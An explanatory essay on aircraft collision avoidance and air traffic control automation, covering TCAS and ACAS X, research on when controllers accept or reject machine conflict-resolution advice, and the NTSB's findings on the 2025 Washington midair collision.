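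In experiments, Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Training helped, but redesigning the traffic display made no significant difference. Crossing climbs look dangerous because they first take the aircraft towards the other's altitude, so crews probably need practice with them even if the autopilot does the flying.

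Airbus also offers a function meant to prevent advisories by making the autopilot approach its assigned altitude more gently when traffic is nearby. Nearly two-thirds of the European advisories were orders to level off, so the function could remove many that crews see as pointless. That might also make crews more willing to obey the rest.

### Should controllers see the advisory?

Under the 2003 rule, controllers still depended on the pilot's radio report. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller didn't notice the message.

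According to a paper for ICAO's 2003 air navigation conference, controllers weren't using TCAS's automatic messages because few control centres had suitable radar and none seemed to have software to decode and display the messages. In 2004, the BFU recommended developing displays for these messages.

Eurocontrol had started a project on the idea in 2003. It reported that most participants in its simulation saw clear benefits. They expected to give fewer contradictory instructions because the automatic message was faster and more reliable than a pilot's report. These were opinions about a display they had just tried. The project ended in 2007. *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project*, SKYbrary's summary, says the project concluded that the display was technically feasible and "may deliver safety benefits".

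The main technical objection is delay. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds on the night of the collision. If TCAS changed an advisory from "descend" to "climb" between two updates, the screen would still show "descend" while the crew were climbing. *RA Downlink*, another SKYbrary article, points out that everything else on the screen is delayed too. That's a fair reply, but controllers are used to allowing for a slightly old position, whereas an advisory that had since been reversed would give them the wrong direction, which is the main thing they need from it.

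A display also can't prevent an instruction that the controller gives before the advisory. The controller at Überlingen first told the Tupolev to descend 7 seconds before TCAS told it to climb. A prompt display might have stopped him from repeating the instruction 14 seconds after he first gave it.

The harder problem is deciding who is responsible for separating the aircraft. Suppose the screen shows that TCAS has told a crew to climb, but they haven't reported it. If the controller stops giving instructions and the crew are ignoring the advisory, nobody is separating the aircraft. That wouldn't be rare, given how many crews don't respond. If the controller keeps giving instructions, the display has achieved nothing, and a court may later ask why the controller contradicted a visible advisory.

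IFATCA, the controllers' federation, has not opposed such displays in principle, but it wants clear roles and responsibilities first, and trials haven't established them. *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2014) reports that simulations at Langen in Germany had again shown the display to be feasible, but had not settled the procedure or the effect on safety. The exercise couldn't reproduce authentic advisories, so the researchers collected no quantitative results. A few countries, apparently including Hungary and the Czech Republic, have adopted the displays anyway.

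The most defensible version would probably treat the displayed advisory as a reason not to issue any new climb or descent instruction, and would transfer responsibility only when the pilot reports the advisory. This would prevent the controller's most dangerous mistake without assuming that the crew are following the advisory.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the four conditions for a reversal. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance. Katz et al. (2025) emphasize both systems in their review of collision avoidance research because regulators have accepted them.

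The designers first describe each situation by a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally and the advice already given. They then estimate how likely each situation is to lead to any other a second later, allowing for pilots who respond late or aircraft that turn unexpectedly. Finally, they assign a huge penalty to a collision, a small one to an advisory and an extra one to reversing an advisory.

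The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation *s* and each possible piece of advice *a*, including silence, it finds the lowest expected total cost

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s′*) ]

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the advice, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and *J*(*s′*) is the expected cost from then on. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, looks up the cost of each option and picks the one with the lowest cost.

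A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 20 to an advisory. If the risk of collision is 0.3% without an advisory and 0.05% with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 30 without the advisory and 20 + 5 = 25 with it, so ACAS X issues the advisory. If the risk without an advisory is only 0.2%, the expected penalty without one is 20, which is below 25, so ACAS X issues no advisory. The real calculation also includes the benefit of waiting, because the conflict may resolve itself and there may still be time to act later.

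Designers can therefore reduce nuisance alerts by raising the penalty the system assigns to issuing an advisory, but if they change nothing else, collision risk rises slightly. ACAS X can have both fewer nuisance alerts and a lower collision risk than TCAS only if it better predicts which encounters need action. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where researchers have been testing ACAS X, told Scientific American that TCAS is safe but "tends to give false alarms" when aircraft fly close together, which they now do more often than in the 1980s.

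ACAS Xa is the version for large airliners. According to ICAO, a companion version, ACAS Xo, has modes for aircraft that are close together on purpose, such as those approaching parallel runways. These modes are a more precise remedy for nuisance alerts than switching TCAS to traffic advisories only, which removes protection against every aircraft.

The evidence for ACAS Xa comes largely from simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared it with TCAS 7.1 in simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Detecting rare failures takes a sample of this size, which no airline could collect from real flights. But such simulations have to assume how pilots will respond, and the European radar data suggest that assuming they obey promptly would be much too optimistic.

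### Can anyone explain its advice?

Individual decisions by ACAS X are harder to explain than those by TCAS. The BFU could name the condition that stopped TCAS from reversing its advisories at Überlingen, and a pilot can understand that condition in a minute. After a similar accident with ACAS X, the immediate explanation might be that one number in a very large table was slightly lower than another. Investigators would then have to work out which penalties and probabilities produced the difference.

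The ACAS X design as a whole is arguably easier to question than that of TCAS. Its designers used the costs to make explicit how much inconvenience they would accept to avoid a collision, whereas in TCAS that judgement is spread across many thresholds. The table is also fixed before takeoff and ACAS X doesn't learn in flight, so engineers can replay the same inputs and get the same advice.

None of this makes much difference to a crew with half a minute to act. They couldn't check TCAS's logic either, and according to FlightGlobal, ACAS Xa gives them familiar displays. They have to rely on the people who tested the system, so explainability matters mainly to investigators, regulators and instructors. It might still affect whether pilots comply, because if instructors can't say why the system gave a surprising advisory, they will find it harder to persuade pilots to obey it.

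### Slow adoption

The FAA has been developing ACAS X since 2008, and its standard for ACAS Xa and Xo equipment took effect in February 2020. ICAO's provisions followed in November 2022. The FAA had already stopped accepting new applications under the latest TCAS standard that March, which should have pushed manufacturers towards the new system. But according to slides the FAA still had online in May 2025, no certifications had been "granted or applied for" under the 2020 standard. A revised version was under review.

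Europe was slower to allow ACAS Xa. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed allowing it in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023). In February 2025 the European Union (2025) changed its rules so that turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, may carry either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Airlines do not have to switch, and ACAS Xa was probably still rare in 2026.

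A 2026 US bill, described in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), would make the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes. Collision avoidance systems stop giving advisories near the ground. The Tupolev's TCAS, for example, gave no resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. Lower limits would protect aircraft for longer on approach, but crews near the ground have the least room to manoeuvre and the most good reasons to refuse an advisory.

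## Experiments on when controllers trust or reject machine advice

Radar recordings show how often crews ignore TCAS, but bad advisories are too rare for the recordings to show whether crews would notice one. In a simulator, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong, but several of the best-known experiments on controllers used only sound advice and tested whether controllers would accept it. Only a few experiments tested whether people would catch a mistake.

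### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may be no more skilled than a beginner.

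An operator who has to take over suddenly also has no time to build an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

People aren't suited to watching for rare faults. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

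Bainbridge argued that if an organisation installs a computer because it decides faster or better than people, nobody can check its decisions in detail as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. To allow closer checking, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this made it less efficient. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

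She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job. Pilots, for example, receive a TCAS advisory about once a decade.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on examples from process plants and cockpits, not an experiment. Controllers were still giving clearances themselves, so their skills stayed in use. Later researchers tried to find out what would happen if controllers mostly watched.

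### Passive monitoring and faulty aids

Free Flight, a proposal for pilots to share responsibility for keeping aircraft separated, would have made controllers into monitors. In a simulation, eighteen controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it, and worse in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic. They probably followed the traffic less closely when they weren't directing it. Gradual skill loss is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison took place within a single experiment.

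Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for handling conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and with less mental effort. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one conflict better without it. This suggests that they had partly relied on the aid to find conflicts, though a single conflict is weak evidence. Attention probably explains the result, and Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to future air traffic management*, later studied both attention and performance under imperfect automation.

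Over-reliance means going along with a machine's mistakes, and under-reliance means rejecting its good advice. In his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) divides over-reliance into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because they have stopped checking the machine.

The design of an aid affects which mistakes people are likely to make. When an aid only detects conflicts, people tend to miss conflicts it doesn't flag, because they take no alert to mean no conflict. When an aid proposes solutions, people may accept a bad one, but they may also reject a good one.

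Earlier research that Westin reviews suggests that people lose trust more sharply after a machine's mistake than after a person's, and that trust in the machine is slow to recover. With experience, though, people's reliance better matches the machine's actual performance. This fits the field evidence that controllers kept responding to true conflict alerts despite many false ones.

### Would controllers accept their own solutions?

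Designers of tools for solving conflicts worried mostly about under-reliance, because controllers kept turning down solutions they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Researchers in the EU-funded MUFASA project asked what would happen if a machine solved conflicts the way the individual controller did. They used the term "strategic conformance" for how closely the machine's approach matched the controller's.

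No software could guarantee such a match, so Westin, then at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and his colleagues faked it:

1. Sixteen volunteers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenes. Twelve were working en route controllers, three were finishing their training and one worked in the tower.
2. Each scene contained one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers showed it four times, rotated and with new names for the exit points, so that nobody would recognise it.
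3. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into "advice".
4. The volunteers then worked the same scenes with what they believed was an automated aid. Half the advice was their own earlier solution, and half was a colleague's different but workable one. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

Afterwards, the volunteers said they hadn't recognised any advice as their own.

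| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Busy traffic | Quiet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers accepted their own solutions about a third more often than their colleagues' (*p* = 0.005). Acceptance also differed significantly between busy and quiet traffic (*p* = 0.004).

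Heavier traffic raised acceptance of the advice almost as much as familiarity did. The busy scenes had 8 to 14 aircraft and the quiet ones 3 to 8. Westin thought that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, the effect of traffic is more worrying than that of familiarity, because busy controllers also have less time to correct the machine's mistakes.

The researchers also varied whether the advice lapsed after 15 seconds (level 5 on the ten-step scale) or the computer carried it out (level 6). This had no detectable effect because the controllers seldom let the time run out.

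Notably, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. Westin counts 64 rejections out of 256, while *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project, gives 61, or 23.8%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

More importantly, none of this advice was dangerous. The researchers told the controllers that every proposal would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for a solution they liked better. Controllers could therefore reject a proposal simply because they preferred another. MUFASA showed what makes controllers accept advice, but it couldn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

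Agreeable advice might weaken oversight. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Suppose that ten of every 100 pieces of advice are faulty, and that a familiar style raises acceptance of these as much as it did for MUFASA's sound advice. Controllers would then accept seven or eight of the faulty ones instead of five or six. The overall acceptance rate would also rise, and a developer might report that as a success.

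### Why they rejected their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three possible explanations for why controllers reject machine advice, with five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees. People might solve conflicts inconsistently, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have helped them understand the advice.

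To test consistency, all 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times. The two aircraft were crossing at right angles, so no solution was obviously best. Westin and colleagues used four definitions of solving a conflict "the same way". By at least one of these, ten controllers were consistent all four times, and everyone was consistent at least three times. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one definition considered only whether the controller turned an aircraft behind the other or in front of it. Someone who decided this by tossing a coin would have about a 63% chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four.

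Controllers were more consistent about broad strategy than about details. In a later analysis, Westin found that they tended to repeat their choice of whether one aircraft passed in front of or behind the other, but not the direction of the turn or the exact heading. They also knew little about their own habits. Seven people consistently had one particular aircraft pass behind the other, yet nobody described that solution when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict.

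Inconsistency is therefore a plausible reason for the rejections in MUFASA, since the advice specified an exact heading or speed. According to the follow-up, the advice in the first experiment mixed exact copies of a controller's solutions with averages of their repeated solutions, so the claim that controllers rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time is probably a little exaggerated.

Inconsistent people are harder for software to imitate, but they aren't necessarily worse at their jobs. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits Bainbridge's paper and defends variability in human performance as "an indispensable asset". A controller who solves a familiar conflict in a new way may be responding to something a model of past choices leaves out.

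The test of distrust was inconclusive. The researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation, and the controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and closer to what they would have done, although both sources offered identical solutions. Two participants also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so someone reading only the log would have mistaken their acceptance for trust.

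The nine trainees tried two displays and preferred the one that gave a fuller picture of the surrounding traffic, but it made no difference to how much advice they accepted. They accepted 14 of the 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With so few proposals, even an effect as large as MUFASA's would amount to only about three extra acceptances, so the test could easily have missed it. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) also reported no significant effect in nine trainees. These appear to be the same nine, so the later paper doesn't add a second negative result.

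In the follow-up, Westin and colleagues proposed that a new tool could begin with solutions close to the controller's own and move towards better ones as trust grew. This might ease the tool's introduction, but controllers would learn to trust one kind of advice and then receive another, so they should be told about the change and shown evidence that the new advice is sound.

### Does it help to show every safe option?

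The MUFASA experiments used versions of a display called the solution space diagram. It draws a ring around an aircraft, colours the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and leaves the safe ones uncoloured. Controllers can use it to check whether the machine's proposal avoids other traffic, and to find alternatives.

Researchers at TU Delft tested whether people with this display could recognise faulty advice. Their 16 participants were students and staff who knew the subject but had never worked as controllers. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. Its radar symbol was in the right place, but the diagram and most of the advice were based on the wrong position. Each person received 16 pieces of advice, six of them faulty.

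Everyone had the diagram, but half the participants could also link it to the radar picture. Clicking on a coloured zone highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone. In complex traffic, people with these links were significantly better at explaining aloud which aircraft had the fault and what was wrong. But they didn't reject significantly more of the faulty advice. Both groups accepted much of it, and only three of the 16 people rejected all or nearly all of it.

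This is partly because people sometimes clicked "accept" without agreeing with the advice. The simulator let them steer an aircraft only after it had given advice about that aircraft, whether or not they accepted the advice. Many clicked "accept" to gain control of the aircraft and then sent it where they wanted. The software recorded these overrides as compliance.

In simple traffic, people with the links also rated the advice lower, whether or not it was faulty. The researchers thought that seeing more solutions may have made people less willing to settle for the one suggested. A display that exposes faults may therefore also increase disagreement with sound advice, although this experiment found no significant increase in rejections.

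Whether that is a cost depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose again that a share *w* of the advice is wrong. A better display makes people reject an extra share Δ*h* of the wrong advice and an extra share Δ*f* of the right advice. If accepting wrong advice costs *L* and rejecting right advice costs *c*, the display is worthwhile when

*w* × Δ*h* × *L* > (1 − *w*) × Δ*f* × *c*

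This example uses invented values of 30 percentage points for Δ*h* and 10 for Δ*f*. If six of 16 pieces of advice are faulty, the display is worthwhile even when accepting faulty advice does only 0.6 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. If one in 100 is faulty, the display is worthwhile only when accepting faulty advice does more than 33 times as much harm.

Advice about a conflict several minutes away would often pass this stricter test, because accepting a bad route can do far more harm than rejecting a good one. A TCAS advisory would probably fail the test, because wrongly following it or wrongly rejecting it can cause a collision.

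Borst, Visser and colleagues asked whether displays of this kind could also help controllers build expertise over time, which would address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. They cited studies of industrial process control in which students gained skill and knowledge over six months with a similar display, though they noted several limitations.

### Advice that comes only when people struggle

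Another way to avoid needless disagreement is to withhold advice until the controller seems to need it. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) built a system that checked whether each instruction created new conflicts. After one, two or three instructions that did, depending on the setting, it offered solutions for the next 30 seconds. People had 15 seconds to reject a solution before the computer carried it out.

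Eighteen students and staff tried the system, and the researchers left out two who performed much worse than the rest. Participants accepted about 85% of the advice. With the most sensitive setting, they created fewer conflicts and triggered fewer conflict alerts than without help. The experiment's only loss of separation came after a participant rejected a proposal. But the more sensitive settings made participants more frustrated, and their overall workload ratings didn't improve.

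Much of the participants' frustration seems to have arisen because the software had no information about their plans. They sometimes deliberately put an aircraft on a conflicting course, intending to turn it again soon. The software counted this as a mistake and interrupted with a different solution.

Their plans weren't necessarily better than the computer's. The automation created three extra conflicts when it handled the traffic alone, while people using the most sensitive setting created eight on average. Some of those eight were deliberate and temporary, so the drop in conflict alerts is better evidence that the advice helped. IJtsma and colleagues still concluded that it may be more useful to help people combine information and leave the decisions to them, at least until software can better infer their intentions.

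### MAHALO's personalised machine learning

The EU's MAHALO project, which ended in 2022, tried to replace MUFASA's replays with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe its main experiment, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they received advice from three models:

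- The personal model imitated the individual controller.
- The group model used a neural network trained on the controllers' pooled solutions.
- The optimised model ignored their preferences and tried to keep aircraft separated with as little detour as possible.

The researchers also varied the explanation. Controllers saw a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a solution space diagram, or both with text that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

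The researchers had too little data to train the personal models properly with machine learning, so they built them from patterns in each controller's solutions. An earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues cite did train personal models on 12 novices, and the models made better predictions for the more consistent novices. A working control centre could collect far more data, but this wouldn't help much with controllers who have no stable style to learn.

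*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research results service, reports that controllers often responded better to personalised advice but sometimes favoured the group or optimised advice. The amount of explanation had no strong effect overall.

The researchers divided the controllers by how much space they usually left between aircraft. For those who left about as much as the optimised model aimed for, responses to its advice stayed the same or improved as the explanations became fuller, and they viewed the advice more favourably than the other controllers did. The explanations probably helped controllers see whether the model aimed for the spacing they preferred. But a controller who preferred the same spacing could still miss a fault in the model's data.

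One of the project's own classifications, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, wrongly treats agreement with the controller as a measure of quality. If the advice matches the controller's approach, the AI is "perfect" when the controller understands the advice and "confusing" when they don't. If the advice doesn't match, the AI is "peculiar" or "stupid". An AI that found a safer solution than the controller's could therefore be rated no higher than "peculiar".

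CORDIS makes the better suggestion that explanations should raise acceptance of a good algorithm and lower acceptance of a bad one. It presents this as a thought experiment, but the experiment would be well worth running. Researchers could mix sound and faulty advice and count an explanation as successful only if it widened the gap between the two acceptance rates.

CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less enthusiastic about accepting every proposal without inspecting it. Their caution seems sensible, but inspecting proposals adds work, as Bainbridge described in 1983. A controller with an advisory system must devise a solution and also compare it with the machine's.

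### How far the simulators resemble a control room

The experiments differed in who took part, how long each run lasted and whether the researchers deliberately made any of the advice faulty.

| Experiment | Participants | Each run | Deliberately faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUFASA | 16, mostly working controllers | 2 minutes, at four times normal speed | None |
| MUFASA follow-up | 5 controllers and 9 trainees | Short scenes, at twice normal speed | None |
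| TU Delft's test of the linked display | 16 students and staff | Just over 3 minutes, at three times normal speed | 6 of 16 pieces |
| IJtsma and colleagues | 18 students and staff | 15 minutes, at twice normal speed | None |
| MAHALO | 34 controllers | About 2.5 minutes, at twice normal speed | None |

None of these runs lasted half an hour, Bainbridge's limit on attention, let alone the months or years in which skills fade. Her argument about skill loss may well apply to controllers, but these experiments don't test it. All except MAHALO also kept every aircraft at one altitude, so controllers couldn't solve a conflict with a climb or descent. MUFASA's 512 responses came from only 16 people at one centre, so it is risky to apply the percentages elsewhere.

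The one experiment in the table with deliberate faults had far more of them than any control room would tolerate, because rare faults take too many sessions to study. If one piece of advice in 1,000 were faulty and each session contained 16, researchers would need about 60 sessions to see one fault and over 6,000 to see a hundred. But frequent faults change how people behave. The TU Delft researchers warned participants that errors could occur and showed them examples in training, so the participants had more reason to be suspicious than a controller whose tool has worked for years.

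Control centres could address this by slipping an occasional piece of faulty advice into controllers' regular simulator training and recording who catches it. Over several years, a large centre might collect enough cases to learn how often its controllers notice a fault they aren't expecting. Centres can't make a live tool fail more often, because deliberate errors would be indefensible with real aircraft, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the tool.

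## The Washington midair collision of 2025

The TU Delft experiment tested whether people would reject a machine's bad advice. On 29 January 2025, a tower controller in Washington instead received a correct warning. A conflict alert went off 26 seconds before an airliner and a helicopter collided. The controller called the helicopter about six seconds after the alert, but all 67 people on the two aircraft died.

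The airliner, American Airlines Flight 5342, was a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people on board. The helicopter, a US Army Black Hawk with a crew of three, was following a published helicopter route down the Potomac River while an instructor evaluated another pilot. The jet's approach to runway 33 crossed that route. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the FAA had no procedure for keeping helicopters and airliners apart there.

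### The last two minutes

The tower relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft becomes responsible for staying clear of it. Visual separation has no fixed minimum distance. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but that word doesn't come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor says he has the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
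| 26 | Conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight |
| 19 | A TCAS traffic advisory sounds in the jet |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind". |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
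| 7 | Conflict alert stops |
| 6 | The instructor tells the other pilot to move left |
| 5 | Another airliner calls the tower, and the controller turns to it |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up sharply |
| 0 | Conflict alert restarts and the aircraft collide, about 278 feet above sea level |

The instructor probably never identified the jet. At the first call it was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark. NTSB investigators viewing similar traffic through night vision goggles found it hard to tell which aircraft was closest. The instructor replied almost at once, and he never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, although he had discussed other traffic earlier. When he moved the helicopter left, he seems to have thought the controller was worried about aircraft to his right, heading for the main runway, but the jet was coming from the left.

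The controller's question didn't include the jet's position, so the instructor could honestly answer yes while looking at the wrong aircraft. FAA rules called for a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend "immediately". The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. It also explained that a busy controller might ask a question instead because doing so takes less thought than working out the other aircraft's direction and distance and how to avoid it.

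A safety alert would still have had little time to work. The controller spent the first few seconds of the alert finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter about 16 miles away. When he first spoke about the conflict, 20 seconds remained before the collision, the minimum that Allendoerfer and colleagues had estimated for a response to a conflict alert.

I would not call this an override. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan, so the alert may not have prompted his call, and telling the helicopter to pass behind the jet was a reasonable attempt to solve the problem. But he then accepted the pilot's word that there was no danger, even though the alert indicated that there was.

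### Why a correct alert carried little information

Conflict alert in the tower consisted of a tone, the letters "CA" flashing beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list at the top of the screen. Three algorithms could trigger it by detecting aircraft converging in straight lines, conflicts caused by manoeuvres, or aircraft already close together. All three produced the same signal, so the controller had to judge for himself how serious the conflict was.

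Washington's controllers heard the tone often. It was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. Sometimes the same alert was audible in more than one transmission, but the NTSB found five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes. Controllers said that alerts often sounded for aircraft flying away from each other, or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

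Visual separation probably made the alerts even less informative. A helicopter pilot who sees a jet and plans to pass safely behind it may still come close enough to trigger an alert. A pilot who is looking at the wrong jet may trigger the same alert. The controller most needed to know which of these was happening, but the software had no data about what the pilot could see.

The NTSB cited the high nuisance rates that Allendoerfer and colleagues had found, and warned that they may desensitise controllers. The concern is reasonable, but this accident is weak evidence for it. Six seconds is a fast response compared with those in another study the NTSB cited, where expert tower controllers' average times to detect various abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The supervisor is a more plausible example of desensitisation, since he didn't remember the alert at all. But he had also been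 supervising for more than two hours without a break, which the NTSB thought had probably made him less attentive.

### Why TCAS gave no instruction

The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" when the helicopter was about a mile away. It couldn't issue a resolution advisory because the jet was about 450 feet above the ground, and during a descent TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories at about 900 feet. Below 400 feet, it would have blocked the spoken traffic advisory too.

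Designers set these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. Early TCAS units could treat aircraft waiting on the ground as threats and instruct a landing crew to avoid them. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts. However, the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits accordingly.

The block resembles the FAA's suppression of low-altitude warnings at Guam, but is much easier to defend because it applies where a sudden descent could be fatal and leaves the traffic advisory in place. Pilots need to know about it, though, and many of the pilots the NTSB interviewed at the airline didn't know the altitude below which resolution advisories stop.

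The traffic advisory was little help to this crew. Their airline's manual told them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre because of a traffic advisory alone. The captain was turning onto the final approach by eye, and the first officer had to watch an airliner taking off from a runway that crossed theirs. The advisory did not give the helicopter's direction, so one of them would have had to check a display before looking outside. For the next nine seconds, the helicopter's lights would have been almost impossible to tell from the city lights behind it.

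The radio might also have reassured the jet's crew. Airliners and helicopters used different frequencies, so the crew couldn't hear the helicopter, but they could hear the controller tell it to pass behind a jet of their type and then approve visual separation. The cockpit recording doesn't show whether they were listening, but if they were, they had good reason to think the helicopter's crew could see them.

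### How much warning other equipment could have given

The NTSB simulated the accident with equipment that one or both aircraft lacked. Some of that equipment uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second. Transmitting this data is called ADS-B Out, and receiving it is called ADS-B In. With ADS-B In, a cockpit display can show which way nearby aircraft are heading, and a spoken alert can tell pilots where to look.

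| Equipment | Who would receive the warning | Seconds before the collision | Situation on the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Jet's crew | 19 | Worked as designed |
| ACAS Xa with its existing altitude limits | Jet's crew | About 27 | No equipment on the market |
| ADS-B In display with spoken alerts | Jet's crew | 59 | No approved product for this type of jet |
| Traffic app on a tablet | Helicopter's crew | 48 | Available, but crews rarely watched it at low level and couldn't hear it |

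Army pilots said flying the low-level routes left them too busy to monitor a tablet. They couldn't hear the tablet's alerts over the noise of the helicopter, and their helmets couldn't play the sound. So the crew had access to software that could have given them a 48-second warning, but they had no practical way to notice the warning.

The helicopter also wasn't broadcasting its position, because its transponder had the wrong settings. This wouldn't have prevented the jet's 59-second warning, because ground stations can send the radar positions of aircraft that aren't broadcasting to aircraft with ADS-B In.

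The NTSB also simulated ACAS Xa with a lower altitude limit. In that case the jet's crew would have received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters that is still in development, also reduced the risk significantly.

These results show what the equipment could have done in this accident, but not how often it would interrupt safe landings. The airport handled about 294,000 airline take-offs and landings in 2024, so roughly 147,000 landings. If a lower limit caused one unnecessary resolution advisory in every 1,000 landings (a hypothetical rate), crews at this airport alone would get almost 150 a year, all close to the ground. FAA studies found that ACAS Xa reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS and improved safety by 20%, so it might allow a lower limit without causing more nuisance alerts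 than pilots get now. The NTSB sensibly asked the FAA to evaluate the change first and require it only if it proves safe.

The longest warnings also come from the equipment that pilots have the least authority to act on. ADS-B In displays give no resolution advisories, and under FAA guidance pilots shouldn't use them to depart from a clearance. A crew with 59 seconds' notice could have looked for the helicopter, asked the controller about it or abandoned the landing. That much notice is much more useful than 19 seconds, but the crew would still have had to decide that something was wrong.

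### What had weakened the controller's authority

The controller could have ordered either aircraft to turn at any time. Using that authority took attention, and he had very little to spare.

The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The tower's procedures normally called for a separate helicopter controller until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but they let the supervisor combine the two positions. The tower had combined them at 3:40 that afternoon and kept them combined until the collision at 8:48 p.m., although enough controllers were on duty to separate them. Nobody could establish why the tower had combined them, because in 2024 it had dropped its requirement to record the reason.

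Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for seven airliners and five helicopters. He spent 60% of the last two minutes talking or listening on the radio. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier. He would have asked for help if he had received two more helicopters, but one left and he carried on. The assistant controller, whose job included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. If the positions had been separate, one controller would have watched only the five helicopters, and the NTSB thought the Army crew might then have received a better and earlier warning.

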